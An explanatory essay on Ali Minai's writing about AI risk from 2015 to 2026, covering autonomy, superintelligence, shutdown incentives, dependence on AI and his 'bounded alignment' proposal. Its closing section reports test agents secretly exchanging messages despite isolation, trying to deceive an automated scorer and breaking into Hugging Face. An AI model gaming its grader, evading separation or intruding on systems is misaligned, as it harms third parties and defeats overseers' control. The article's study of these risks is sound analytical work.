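# Ali Minai on AI Risk: His 3 Quarks Daily Essays and Later Writing, 2015 to 2026

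## Ali Minai and his 2015 essay on the fear of AI

Ali Minai is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Cincinnati who studies biological and artificial neural networks. He also writes essays for *3 Quarks Daily*, a web magazine that S. Abbas Raza founded in 2004. The magazine publishes original essays by its editors and guest columnists on Mondays, and on other days it links to articles from around the web on science, philosophy, politics and the arts. It published Minai's "Fearing Artificial Intelligence" on Monday, 31 August 2015.

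He has written about AI risk only occasionally. His next essay on the subject, in 2021, distinguishes levels of autonomy in machines and discusses superintelligence and human dependence on AI. From 2023 he wrote about large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a 2025 research paper he proposed "bounded alignment", a standard of AI behaviour that he thinks engineers can actually reach. In 2026 he contributed to a report on NeuroAI, the field where neuroscience and AI meet.

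### An engineer who models brains

Minai received his doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of Virginia in 1991. For his dissertation, he studied the robustness of feed-forward neural networks, in which signals run one way from input to output. He then spent two years there building computer models of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that animals use for memory and navigation. He moved to Cincinnati in 1993, according to the International Neural Network Society's biography *Ali Minai*. He was president of that society in 2015–16, when he wrote the essay on fear. His work on back-propagation, the standard method by which a neural network learns from its errors, dates back to 1990, 25 years before the essay. The publications in the University of Cincinnati's directory entry *Ali A Minai, Ph.D* also cover brain rhythms, robot navigation and the mining of news text.

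This scattered output is connected by the study of complex adaptive systems, which consist of many interacting parts that adjust to their surroundings. *INTRODUCTION AND MISSION*, a page from the Complex Adaptive Systems Lab, which Minai directs, lists markets, cities, insect colonies and the nervous system as examples. Researchers in this field assume that the same basic principles govern all of these systems, so a finding about ants may carry over to neurons. One such principle is emergence, in which the whole behaves in ways that the parts do not alone, as when ants build a nest that no single ant has planned. Minai has also applied the idea to creativity, with a National Science Foundation grant of about $1 million for "The Hunting of the Spark", a project on how new ideas arise in networks of people. His current work, according to his University of Cincinnati profile page, *Ali A. Minai,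 Ph.D*, centres on navigation models borrowed from biology and on the relationship between natural and artificial intelligence.

This background probably influences his view of risk. Someone who has spent a career working on systems whose behaviour can't be found in their individual parts has reason to doubt that a designer can predict what an intelligent machine will do from its design.

### The vocabulary of the debate

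An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Because the loss must be permanent, a war or epidemic from which people eventually recover does not count, however terrible.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with broad and flexible competence, unlike a program that can only play chess. Minai uses the term more strictly, for autonomous agents that act on their own behalf. A machine that was extremely capable at many tasks but only did what people asked would not be AGI in his sense.

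Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every domain, defined more simply in the *Superintelligence FAQ* as a mind much more intelligent than any human. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi traces the idea to the 1960s and to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The argument also assumes that each redesign makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder, and that progress is limited by a shortage of intelligence, when the limit might instead be experiments, factories or electricity.

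Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values or preferences. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risks, gave an example in an interview for Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. A passenger who tells a super-intelligent car to reach the airport as fast as possible will arrive chased by helicopters and covered in vomit. The car has done exactly what the passenger asked, but the passenger didn't mention everything a human driver would have taken for granted. Alignment is difficult largely because there are so many of these unstated requirements.

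### A year of warnings

By the time Minai wrote, famous people had been warning about AI for most of a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book by Brundage (2015), appeared online in the journal *Futures* in the same month as Minai's essay. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". His reasoning was close to Good's. He argued that a machine could redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, called AI "the biggest existential threat". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said he was worried about superintelligence too, but he expected machines to take over many jobs some decades before it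 arrived, which he thought could be good if people managed it well.

None of the three was an AI researcher, and sceptics noticed. The blog post *The Future Threat of AI* (2014), which reproduces Hawking's words at length, attributed the fuss to the names attached to it and predicted a media distraction of "a day or two", but the attention lasted longer. In January 2015 the website Edge published answers from nearly 200 public intellectuals to the question of what they thought about machines that think. Bensinger (2015), in *What to think about machines that think*, records that the text of the question mentioned Bostrom, existential risks and Hawking's remark. Some people working in AI were worried too. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had called superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century", and the company had made an ethics board a condition of its sale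 to Google.

In July 2015, Tegmark's institute released an open letter on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Hawking, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among its roughly 2,500 signatories. They feared something much more concrete than superintelligence, an arms race in cheap machines that an army, a dictator or a terrorist could use to kill, and they asked for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. Such a weapon doesn't need general intelligence, only the ability to find its way, recognise a target and perhaps coordinate with others like it.

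Minai had some experience with those ingredients. For more than a decade, he and his colleagues had published methods for teams of uncrewed aircraft to search an area together. A 2006 paper dealt with how such a team should divide its effort between searching and responding to the targets it finds. The papers are about coordination, and it would be unfair to read them as weapons designs. But unlike Hawking, Minai could judge from experience in 2015 how near this technology was.

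### Two levels of concern

"Fearing Artificial Intelligence" uses the celebrity warnings and the weapons letter as background. Minai opens by dividing the worries into two levels, which the public discussion tended to treat as one.

The near-term level concerns machines that people were already building or could see how to build. These machines may take people's jobs and make life-or-death decisions without accountability. Minai expected these problems within a decade or two, between about 2025 and 2035. Neither problem requires a machine that wants anything. Even a program that doesn't understand what a job is can replace a clerk by doing the work more cheaply.

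Accountability is a subtler matter than unemployment. When a soldier shoots a civilian, a court can try the soldier or the officer who gave the order. When a machine picks the target, the commander can say that the machine chose, the manufacturer can say that the army deployed it, and the programmer can say that nobody could have foreseen this case. All three may be telling the truth. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, though its depth is open to dispute. One reply is that the law already handles dangerous things that have no will, such as defective brakes, by holding the maker or owner liable even if nobody meant harm. That works well enough for compensation but less well for blame, which is what people usually want after a killing. The concern also applies outside war, since a self-driving car or a hospital's triage software can make decisions that lead to deaths.

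Minai's other level is takeover by truly intelligent machines. He calls this prospect distant, "though perhaps not as distant as we might like". This forecast is hard to fault and hard to use because it gives no date or probability. His view falls between those of Floridi and Musk. Floridi, writing soon afterwards, called true AI "utterly implausible" and compared people who feared it to someone who panics about monsters in a dark room when they could turn on the light. Musk thought AI was already the greatest threat of all. Among the famous names, Gates is the closest to Minai. He also expected the effect on jobs to come first and the danger from superintelligence later, though he was more optimistic about jobs.

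Sorting dangers by date does not settle which of them deserve attention now. The near ones arguably do, because they are almost certain to arrive and because people can study real machines instead of imagined ones. But a society can correct its mistakes in handling automation, while it could not undo a permanent loss of control over its future. Preparation for takeover would then have to be finished before the danger appears, and when to begin depends on how long the work takes and whether anyone can usefully do it before the machines exist. Someone who thinks alignment will take fifty years and the machines forty should be alarmed even though the threat is distant. The two-level division is compatible both with that alarm and with leaving takeover to a later generation.

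### Raza's objection

Raza (2015), the magazine's founder, answered the Edge question that January with *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that fears of enslavement or extinction wrongly assume machines will have human-like purposes of their own, which in his view only a full Darwinian process of reproduction, variation and natural selection could produce. Whether engineers build an AI from separate programs or copy the working structure of the brain, he wrote, they will end up choosing its values. He therefore thought that even an intelligent weapon would only carry out its makers' intentions and would be no more of a threat to humanity at large than weapons already are.

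This is partly right. Anyone who predicts a takeover needs to explain where the machine's goals come from, and high intelligence alone doesn't explain that. But choosing a machine's values does not guarantee that we have nothing to fear from it. Tegmark's car has only the purpose its passenger gave it, and the ride still goes wrong. As a safeguard, Raza proposed basic imperatives that the AI could not modify, something like a more comprehensive version of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. Tegmark commented that almost all the stories about those laws are about how they go wrong. It is also doubtful that engineers "choose" a system's values when it learns from data. They choose the data and the measure of success, and the system's dispositions are whatever training produces.

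Raza's argument hardly affects Minai's near-term level, since a machine without a will of its own can still put people out of work, or kill in circumstances where nobody is held responsible. Raza would have had to count those as harms that humans do to one another with a new tool, and perhaps they are. His argument is a stronger objection to Minai's other level, the prospect of takeover, which seems to require a machine that acts for itself. Raza thought no such machine would arrive on anything shorter than a geological timescale. Minai evidently thought takeover could come sooner, since he called the prospect distant but not safely so.

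## The 2021 essay on autonomy, superintelligence and dependence

In 2015 Minai called a machine takeover distant and gave no date for it. He returned to the subject in 2021 with "Between Golem and God", an essay about what a machine would need to be generally intelligent and whether its makers could still control it.

### A servant made of clay

A golem, in Jewish legend, is a clay figure that its maker brings to life to work as a strong and obedient servant. Vudka (2020), in *Golem in the age of artificial intelligence*, notes that in most of the stories the golem becomes independent of its masters and wreaks havoc on them. The comparison suits AI because people also want it to be a worker that is more powerful than they are but still obeys them. The God of Minai's title presumably stands for the opposite extreme, a being that answers to nobody.

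A golem can be dangerous because it follows a careless order literally, like Tegmark's airport car, or because it has stopped following orders. Minai's argument is mainly about the second danger, since he emphasizes machines that motivate themselves.

### Autonomy and versatility

Minai defines autonomy as the ability to make decisions without external forcing, and he divides it into four levels: passive, active, tactical and strategic. On a natural reading of the names, the levels are roughly as follows. Passive software, such as a phone's face recognition, acts only when someone gives it an input. An active system, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, keeps sensing and moving without waiting for requests, but always performs the same task. A tactical system also chooses how to reach a goal it is given. A self-driving car, for example, picks the route to the address its passenger enters and decides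 when to overtake. A strategic system also chooses its own goals, as people and animals do. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation, although researchers already include them in their classifications.

Minai plots autonomy on a chart against versatility, the range of different tasks a system can handle. People easily confuse the two when they call a system advanced. A face-recognition system is low on both. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. It was as narrow as a face-recognition system but arguably more autonomous, because it chose its own moves. AGI would be high on both.

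*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) later profiled AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car and two chatbots in a similar way, but with four properties. Two, autonomy and generality, are close to Minai's. The others are goal complexity and efficacy, roughly how much an agent can affect its surroundings. The lack of efficacy is a weakness in Minai's chart. The chart would place a narrow program with little autonomy next to the face-recognition system, even if the program were connected to a missile battery and could kill a great many people.

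Minai allows for more than one way of drawing the border between safe and risky AI on the chart. If the border were a ceiling on autonomy, engineers could safely make a system as versatile as they liked, provided it never chose its own goals. If the border sloped, so that more versatile systems became risky at lower levels of autonomy, a Go program could safely have a level of autonomy that would be dangerous in a machine able to write software, trade shares and run a laboratory. A sloping border seems more plausible, because a machine with many skills has more ways to cause harm when it makes a bad decision. AGI in Minai's sense is on the risky side of either border.

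### Why Minai thinks nobody can hold the border

His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence requires embodiment (a body, physical or virtual, through which to sense and act), self-motivation, and the freedom to explore.
2. Systems with these properties are complex, and their behaviour is emergent.
3. Nobody can therefore locate the border between safe and risky AI, or keep machines from crossing it.

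The first premise is modeled on animals. A young rat gets hungry, wanders about and learns the layout of a place by moving through it, without anyone giving it a list of tasks. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Minai makes the assumption explicit by taking "the intelligence of living agents" as the archetype of general intelligence. He also concludes that near-total human control of AGI agents is impossible even in principle.

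The first premise may be true by definition, since AGI in Minai's strict sense needs motivation of its own. The premise is substantive only if it is about competence, meaning that no machine could match the breadth of human ability without a body, motives and freedom. Chatbots have made that harder to believe. ChatGPT, which appeared the year after the essay, has no body and acts only when prompted, yet it can write a program, a sonnet or a letter to the bank. It belongs in the high-versatility, low-autonomy corner of Minai's chart, which should be empty if breadth requires autonomy.

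*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) challenges the same link from the developer's side. It treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, which developers can make separately from decisions about capability. A company could build a very capable agent and still require it to ask permission at every step. But the paper uses "autonomy" to mean how far an agent acts without a user's involvement, whereas Minai's premise is about where the agent's motives come from. An employee who needs approval for every purchase may still have ambitions of their own. The paper therefore shows that developers can restrict what a capable agent is allowed to do, but it doesn't show that the agent will have no aims of its own.

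The essay also moves too quickly from emergence to loss of control. The temperature of a gas emerges from the motion of its molecules, yet engineers predict and control it very well. Brewers have managed yeast for thousands of years without being able to predict what any one cell will do. Emergence makes control difficult when the parts keep adapting and the whole system has aims that may conflict with the controller's, so the argument depends heavily on self-motivation.

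People might stay well away from the border even if they can't see it, but the machines that are safest by this standard are also the least capable, a trade-off that Minai later made central to his research paper. Staying away also works only if everyone does it. A company or an army that gains an advantage by moving a little closer will be tempted to do so, and nobody can show it that it has gone too far. This is enough to support Minai's claim that the border can't be defended.

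### Three reasons for not worrying

Minai lists three reasons people give for dismissing runaway superintelligence: AGI will never come, it will come but will not want to grow, or engineers can build it without the drive for power.

Minai's premises leave open the possibility that AGI will never come. If anything, they make it look harder to build, since a machine would need much of what an animal has. But brains exist, and it would be odd for someone who has spent his career modelling them to think that no machine could ever do what they do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a story from physics to warn against being confident that AGI is impossible. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

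The idea that AGI will not want to grow is less plausible under Minai's premises. A system that motivates itself and explores freely will acquire aims that nobody chose for it, so its makers cannot promise that growth will not be one of them.

Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur who became a theorist of the brain, thinks engineers can build intelligent machines without a drive for power. He argues that intelligence comes from the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which learns a model of the world. He compares this model to a map, which can show the way to a place but has no wish to go there. Hunger, fear and ambition come from older parts of the brain, he says, and engineers can copy the neocortex without copying those. Raza argued similarly in 2015 that machines will have only the purposes people give them, though he based his argument on evolution rather than anatomy.

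If Minai is right about self-motivation, a neocortex without drives would never become generally intelligent, because nothing would make it explore. Hawkins partly concedes this when he says that designers will have to give robots building a settlement on Mars some motivation, so that they don't lie in the sun all day. But a machine that pursues any fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective when it is off. It has similar reasons to acquire resources, even if nobody builds in a desire for power. Russell had already made this argument against Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Hawkins's remaining option is a neocortex without drives, which a human consults like a map. It may well be safe and extremely useful, but it is not AGI in Minai's sense, so the two disagree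 less on this point than they appear to.

### Is Minai fair to Russell?

Minai also discusses *Human Compatible*, Russell's book on how to keep control of superintelligent machines. Russell is a fair representative of the hope that AI can be both powerful and obedient, but describing only his aim leaves out his mechanism for achieving it, which is the original part of the book.

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, blames the danger on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it optimises that objective even if they specified it wrongly. He proposes three alternative principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty is supposed to make the machine defer to people. If its owner reaches for the off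 switch, the machine has evidence that it was about to do something the owner would dislike.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a robot is considering an action that has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 4 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20), and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the owner decide, a well-informed owner will permit the action in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so deferring is worth 8 on average (0.8 × 10). A robot that was certain of the owner's wishes would gain nothing by deferring. The advantage also shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 8 − 12*e*, so the robot does better to act without asking once *e* exceeds one third. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem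 of Control*, Russell reports a general result of this kind by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who also allowed for imperfectly rational humans.

Russell wants systems "of arbitrary intelligence" that have no interests of their own, so it would be unfair to read him as asking engineers to keep machines below some safe level of intelligence. On Minai's chart, such systems would have as much versatility as possible, plenty of freedom to choose their means, and no strategic autonomy. Minai's first premise implies that nobody can build such a system.

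Russell and Minai agree about more than this suggests. Russell writes that if the task were to control a highly intelligent machine that already existed, "we would be toast". He also rules out copying human brains electronically or evolving programs in simulation, because these methods guarantee that nobody will understand the result. Minai's AGI, which develops through free exploration and behaves in emergent ways, looks much like a machine that Russell thinks nobody should build. They disagree about whether general intelligence can be achieved any other way.

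A little evidence supports Russell's proposal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that complex "assistance games", the formal version of the proposal, can be solved in practice. The test was a game in which an assistant helps someone build in *Minecraft* without knowing in advance what the person wants. This result answers the complaint that the mathematics would never scale beyond toy examples. It doesn't address Minai's objection, because the assistant's only purpose is to help, and he doubts that a generally intelligent agent could be kept to a purpose like that.

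### "Ultron can wait"

Minai ranks dependence on AI above machine rule as a danger. He thinks people will become dependent on AI long before machines are in a position to rule them. He sums up the ranking as "Ultron can wait," referring to the robot in Marvel's comics and films that turns on its creators and tries to wipe out humanity.

People can become dependent on AI even if it never rebels, because its obedience is what makes it so easy to rely on. Russell, who shares this worry, describes it as a tragedy of the commons. Any one person may reasonably decide not to spend years learning a skill that machines already have, but if everyone decides this, nobody will be able to do without the machines. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on teaching and learning to keep civilisation going, and he thinks the process would be very hard to restart. The machines he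 proposes might even advise against such reliance, and people might overrule them.

Dependence also makes a system harder to shut down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but still be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative. A hospital whose staff no longer know how to schedule operating theatres by hand is in this position. The paper recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions, all of which cost money even when nothing goes wrong.

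Minai's ranking seems to conflict with his claim about the border, since he treats the danger as far off while holding that nobody can see where AI becomes dangerous. He can partly defend the ranking, because it is possible to know that a border is distant without knowing exactly where it is. His first premise provides a test of distance, since it implies that a system with no body, no motives of its own and no freedom to explore is a long way from AGI. By that test he was entitled in 2021 to say that dependence would come first. But the test becomes less reassuring each time engineers add one of the missing ingredients, and on his own argument nobody will be able to tell which addition makes AI dangerous.

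The word "wait" is harder to defend. Even if Minai has the order of events right, a distant danger may need early preparation, as Russell illustrates with an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. A border that nobody can see strengthens the case for preparing early, because people would have no warning that time was running out.

The ranking also assumes that dependence and loss of control are separate dangers, though dependence may lead to loss of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how humans could permanently lose their influence without any machine seeking power, as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, and institutions that no longer need people stop responding to them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists heavy reliance on automation as one way to lose control, and gives the example of an army that can't remove AI from its defences without endangering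 the country. If dependence, which Minai ranks as the nearer danger, led to a permanent loss of control, the result would be an existential catastrophe.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these gradual scenarios assume AI will keep advancing unchallenged. The objection is reasonable, since workers strike, voters change governments and regulators sometimes act. But people can resist only while they still have the skills and institutions to manage without the machines, and dependence erodes both. If Minai is right that dependence comes first, people are best able to act against Ultron during the years when he is supposed to be waiting.

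## From language models to bounded alignment, 2023 to 2026

Minai next wrote about AI risk in "The Ghost in the Machine", a two-part essay from 2023 about LLMs like ChatGPT. He holds that LLMs have no agency of their own and no tasks to pursue when no one is using them.

A programmer can change this without altering the model, usually by running it in a loop. A program gives the LLM a goal and prompts it for the next step, carries out that step with a web browser or some other tool, then reports the result to the LLM and prompts it again. Together, the program and the LLM form an AI agent, which may work for hours without supervision. Minai thinks agents built on LLMs are likely to be "a critical factor in the risks posed by AI", and that they may become real minds, though alien ones.

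On his 2021 chart, the loop adds autonomy to a system that is already versatile. The agent still takes its goal from a person, so it doesn't meet all his requirements for AGI. But the loop costs very little compared with training the LLM, so people could move AI towards the border between safe and risky without any breakthrough in the science of minds.

### "Almost always acceptable"

In *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) explains how safe he thinks autonomous agents can be. His standard, bounded alignment, requires an agent's behaviour to be "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone who deals with the agent or is affected by it. The behaviour need not be the best possible. He takes the name from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that real decision-makers lack the time and information to find the best option and so settle for one that is good enough. Minai writes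 that people should expect no more of AGI than they expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

Minai thinks perfect alignment is out of reach partly because values are vague. People of different cultures and ideologies disagree about them, and an agent must apply them in situations that its training never covered. He dislikes even the word "alignment", because it implies that there is a single thing to align with. He thinks an agent needs a personal code of ethics, and that somebody will object to whatever code it has, just as somebody objects to any person's.

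He also thinks intelligence is risky in itself. An agent that can serve the full range of people's needs must be able to set goals, act on its own and keep learning, and an agent with those abilities can do harm even if its makers only wanted a servant.

He regards complexity as the most fundamental obstacle. As in 2021, he argues that an agent's behaviour is emergent, but he now adds that its values are emergent too and may change with experience. The agent's surroundings are complex too, so designers can't foresee every situation it will meet. If an agent's senses and powers are very unlike ours, we may have no common terms in which to agree with it on values.

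Minai's argument from unpredictability rules out a guarantee covering every action, but it leaves open how reliable an agent could be about the few actions that matter most. A bank manager can't predict what a cashier will say at lunch, but can be fairly sure that the cashier won't burn down the branch. Minai can accept this, since bounded alignment requires this sort of reliability.

### What a useful agent must give up

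The paper replaces the invisible border of 2021 with a trade-off between safety and performance. Minai calls the traits of a submissive agent S-attributes, for safety. They include obedience, reliability, honesty, transparency and concern for others. An agent with only these would be harmless but not very useful, so it also needs P-attributes, for performance. Minai lists thirteen: autonomy, self-motivation, creativity, imagination, introspection, versatility, broad perception, deep concepts, control over its own attention, the agility to revise its plans, flexible behaviour, exceptional abilities that humans lack, and lifelong learning.

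His argument for the P-attributes starts from the problem illustrated by Tegmark's airport car, that no instruction can rule out every harmful way of carrying it out. Situations that nobody planned for also keep arising. So the user can only name the final goal, and the agent has to work out the intermediate goals and the means as it goes along, which is the work a servant is meant to spare people.

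Minai overstates the case when he says that even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need *all* thirteen attributes. Some of them are abilities humans lack, and human waiters manage without them. A waiter with modest ambitions and little imagination may also be very good at the job. If many useful jobs require only some of the attributes, developers can leave out the most dangerous ones and still have a product to sell.

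The step from usefulness to danger is harder to assess. An agent that can imagine, plan and act alone can also deceive, disobey and hurt people, and Minai calls these abilities "features, not bugs" for any agent in a dangerous world. But most of the P-attributes are abilities, while most of the S-attributes are dispositions, and an agent can have both. It can be creative without being less honest, just as a conjuror who is expert at deception may be scrupulously honest about money.

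The trade-off is most convincing for two of the thirteen, self-motivation and lifelong learning, because they threaten the agent's dispositions directly. A self-motivated agent has its own goals, so it will sometimes have a reason to disobey. An agent that learns throughout a very long life may lose its good "factory settings", either gradually or because it decides to drop them. Minai adds that the trade-off is worse than the one people face with nuclear or chemical weapons, partly because a weapon does nothing until somebody uses it and cannot make itself more capable.

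Minai shows that a capable agent could do harm and that nobody can guarantee it won't. Both points are also true of surgeons and airline pilots, whom people trust with their lives for good reason. Minai doesn't estimate how likely disaster is, and to do so he would need evidence about what capable agents are disposed to do, and how often. He says that agents much more intelligent than people may turn out to be benevolent "or not", and that humans may be no more able to shape their attitudes than chimpanzees are to shape ours.

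### Raised by wolves

Minai's evidence about dispositions comes from how companies train their models. They first train a base model on an enormous amount of data, good and bad, and then use feedback to teach it to prefer acceptable answers. He compares this to trying to civilize an adult raised by wolves, except that the model is a worse case because it already has vast knowledge. The result is a "thin veneer of civility". He sees signs of what lies under it in jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its restraints, and in work by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that some models had picked up a consistent preference for themselves over certain humans.

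He also doubts the other safeguards. Anthropic trains its models on a written constitution, but the constitution can only cover what its writers thought of. He considers it useful to study a network's internal representations for signs of trouble, but thinks this is likely to become infeasible in very large systems that keep learning. Monitors have to anticipate the ways an agent may fail, and he doesn't expect them to keep up with an agent that can out-think people.

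His remedy begins with mutual understanding. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that no human can know what it is like to be a bat. Even so, people understand why a bee stings when somebody swats at it, because they defend themselves too and share much of their biology and many of their drives with other animals. An AGI with a different substrate, different needs and no natural lifespan would share almost none of this, so people could not guess its motives as they guess a bee's. Minai therefore wants engineers to make agents more like animals in how they perceive, think and want. He also wants them to build in traits that make an agent easier to teach, and perhaps some fixed features that expose misbehaviour early.

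Trainers would then teach the agents values in stages, matching the values to what the agents could do at each stage, until breaking them became "mentally intolerable". Children learn not to throw tantrums long before they could do much damage, and they still hold back when they are stronger. Owners house-train puppies on the same principle. Minai admits that an agent's conscience could still fail under stress or bad influence, as a person's can.

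He returned to the idea in a statement called "Natural AI". *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) printed it alongside statements by other participants in an August 2025 workshop. Minai writes that engineers should set out to build "dogs, not wolves", agents that are ethical by inclination and choice rather than by compulsion. He also puts more weight on design than he did in his earlier paper. Evolution gave animal brains a specific structure before they learned anything, whereas an LLM starts with a regular, generic structure that the training data then shapes. He thinks this makes hidden misalignments more likely. He wants engineers to treat AGI agents as new species and choose their natures deliberately.

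### Does a safe machine have to be like us?

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper Minai posted on 17 May 2025. *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, a philosophical article published in *Mind & Language* in 2026, shows a similar suspicion of perfect solutions. It questions whether alignment is all-or-nothing, mainly technical, or realistically achievable. The philosopher Carlsmith makes the strongest opposing case in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, though he isn't responding to Minai. He disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect AI with alien motives to destroy humanity.

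Carlsmith agrees that AI systems may well have strange motives and that this makes their behaviour harder to predict, but he denies that they must be human-like to be safe. An AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would be a catastrophe if it pursued them with superhuman power. He thinks nobody should build an AI with long-term goals of its own. He wants developers to aim for one that follows instructions and refuses any chance to go rogue, such as a chance to resist shutdown. It must refuse these chances, whatever goes on inside it. He compares such an AI to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough to use.

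Carlsmith also gives a reason to doubt the wolf comparison. Unlike a man raised by wolves, who has never heard of honesty, a base model has read more about it than any human ever will. Carlsmith argues that learning human concepts this early makes them more likely to shape the model's motives, and that fairly simple training has already produced good behaviour that carries over to new situations. This doesn't refute Minai, since a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but it does mean that later training can build on concepts the model already has.

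Researchers could test this by training two models on the same material, teaching one its values from the start and the other only at the end, and comparing how easily each one's good behaviour breaks down. Minai reports no such test. His case for staged learning rests on an analogy with children, but children also need affection and depend on their parents for years, which may account for much of the effect of teaching them values early.

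The analogy with dogs has a similar weakness. Humans turned wolves into dogs over thousands of years by controlling which animals bred, which they could do because they were cleverer than the animals. Minai's own remark about chimpanzees implies that people would not have this advantage over an AGI much more intelligent than they are, so the AGI would have to stay docile after it had surpassed them.

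A more animal-like agent may also be more dangerous in some respects. Minai believes that the drives of any generally intelligent agent grow out of basic ones, notably self-preservation, and that dominance-seeking is among the results. A machine built with the same structure of drives would have a reason to resist being switched off. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester whose statement appears in the same report by Fellous and colleagues, distinguishes human-like AI from systems like the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, which can answer any question but has no desires of its own. He thinks alignment and control are urgent concerns mainly for human-like AI, and warns that an agent forced to serve people might come to see them as a threat.

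Minai would reply that people don't have this choice, because agents will "inevitably" become more natural as they approach AGI. If he is right, it is better to build a tame machine than to end up with a wild one. But if machines without animal drives can do most of what people want, his remedy would introduce an avoidable danger.

### A thousand lapses a day

Bounded alignment is a reasonable standard for one agent. Minai, however, expects millions or even billions of them, and "almost always" means something different at that scale. He gives no figures, so the ones that follow are invented for illustration and are not his. Suppose there are a million agents, each making 1,000 decisions a day, and that one decision in a million is unacceptable:

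1,000,000 agents × 1,000 decisions × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 unacceptable decisions a day

Each agent does something unacceptable only once in 1,000 days, or a little less than three years, which few people could match, but the population as a whole does so every minute and a half. With a billion agents, there would be a million unacceptable acts a day.

Whether this is tolerable depends on how bad the lapses are, and the definition doesn't mention severity. If one unacceptable decision in a million were catastrophic, the million agents would cause a catastrophe about every 1,000 days. At one in a billion, they would cause one about every 2,700 years. The agents would satisfy bounded alignment equally well in both cases. The standard needs a separate and much stricter limit for the worst outcomes, like those regulators set for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

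Copying could also make the agents' lapses coincide, even if they still averaged 1,000 a day. If the agents were identical copies with a shared flaw, all million might behave perfectly for 1,000 days and then fail on the same day. Courts, insurers and police can cope far better with a steady trickle of misconduct than with everyone misbehaving at once. People's standards for one another depend partly on the fact that no two people have quite the same faults.

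Minai points out that AGI agents could easily copy their minds. He uses this to show how alien they would be, but doesn't ask how it affects a standard based on individual humans. He also suggests that developers might limit themselves to a few well-understood models, comparable to species. This would make agents easier to study and would also spread any flaw more widely. Lifelong learning would make the copies diverge, but developers could then infer less about each one from tests run before release.

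### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They were trying to learn how an automated scorer graded their work so that they could deceive it, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues.

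This supports what Minai wrote in 2023 about agents built on LLMs and shows that closely related agents can fail together. Of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. Nearly all the attackers ran on the same internal model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. They were also reading one another's messages, so it is impossible to tell how much of their agreement came from shared training and how much from persuasion. Either would make it unsafe to assume that agents lapse independently.

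The evidence on drives is harder to reconcile with Minai's view. He writes that an agent without curiosity, self-preservation and goals of its own couldn't succeed in a complex and hazardous world. These agents had no bodies and started from tasks people had given them, yet they organised research projects that lasted longer than any one agent's run. Some risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something, which does not look like self-preservation. The investigators had an AI system sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It identified an interest in the scorer in 97 and a wish to help peers or the group in 21, though the investigators did not check the sorting in detail.

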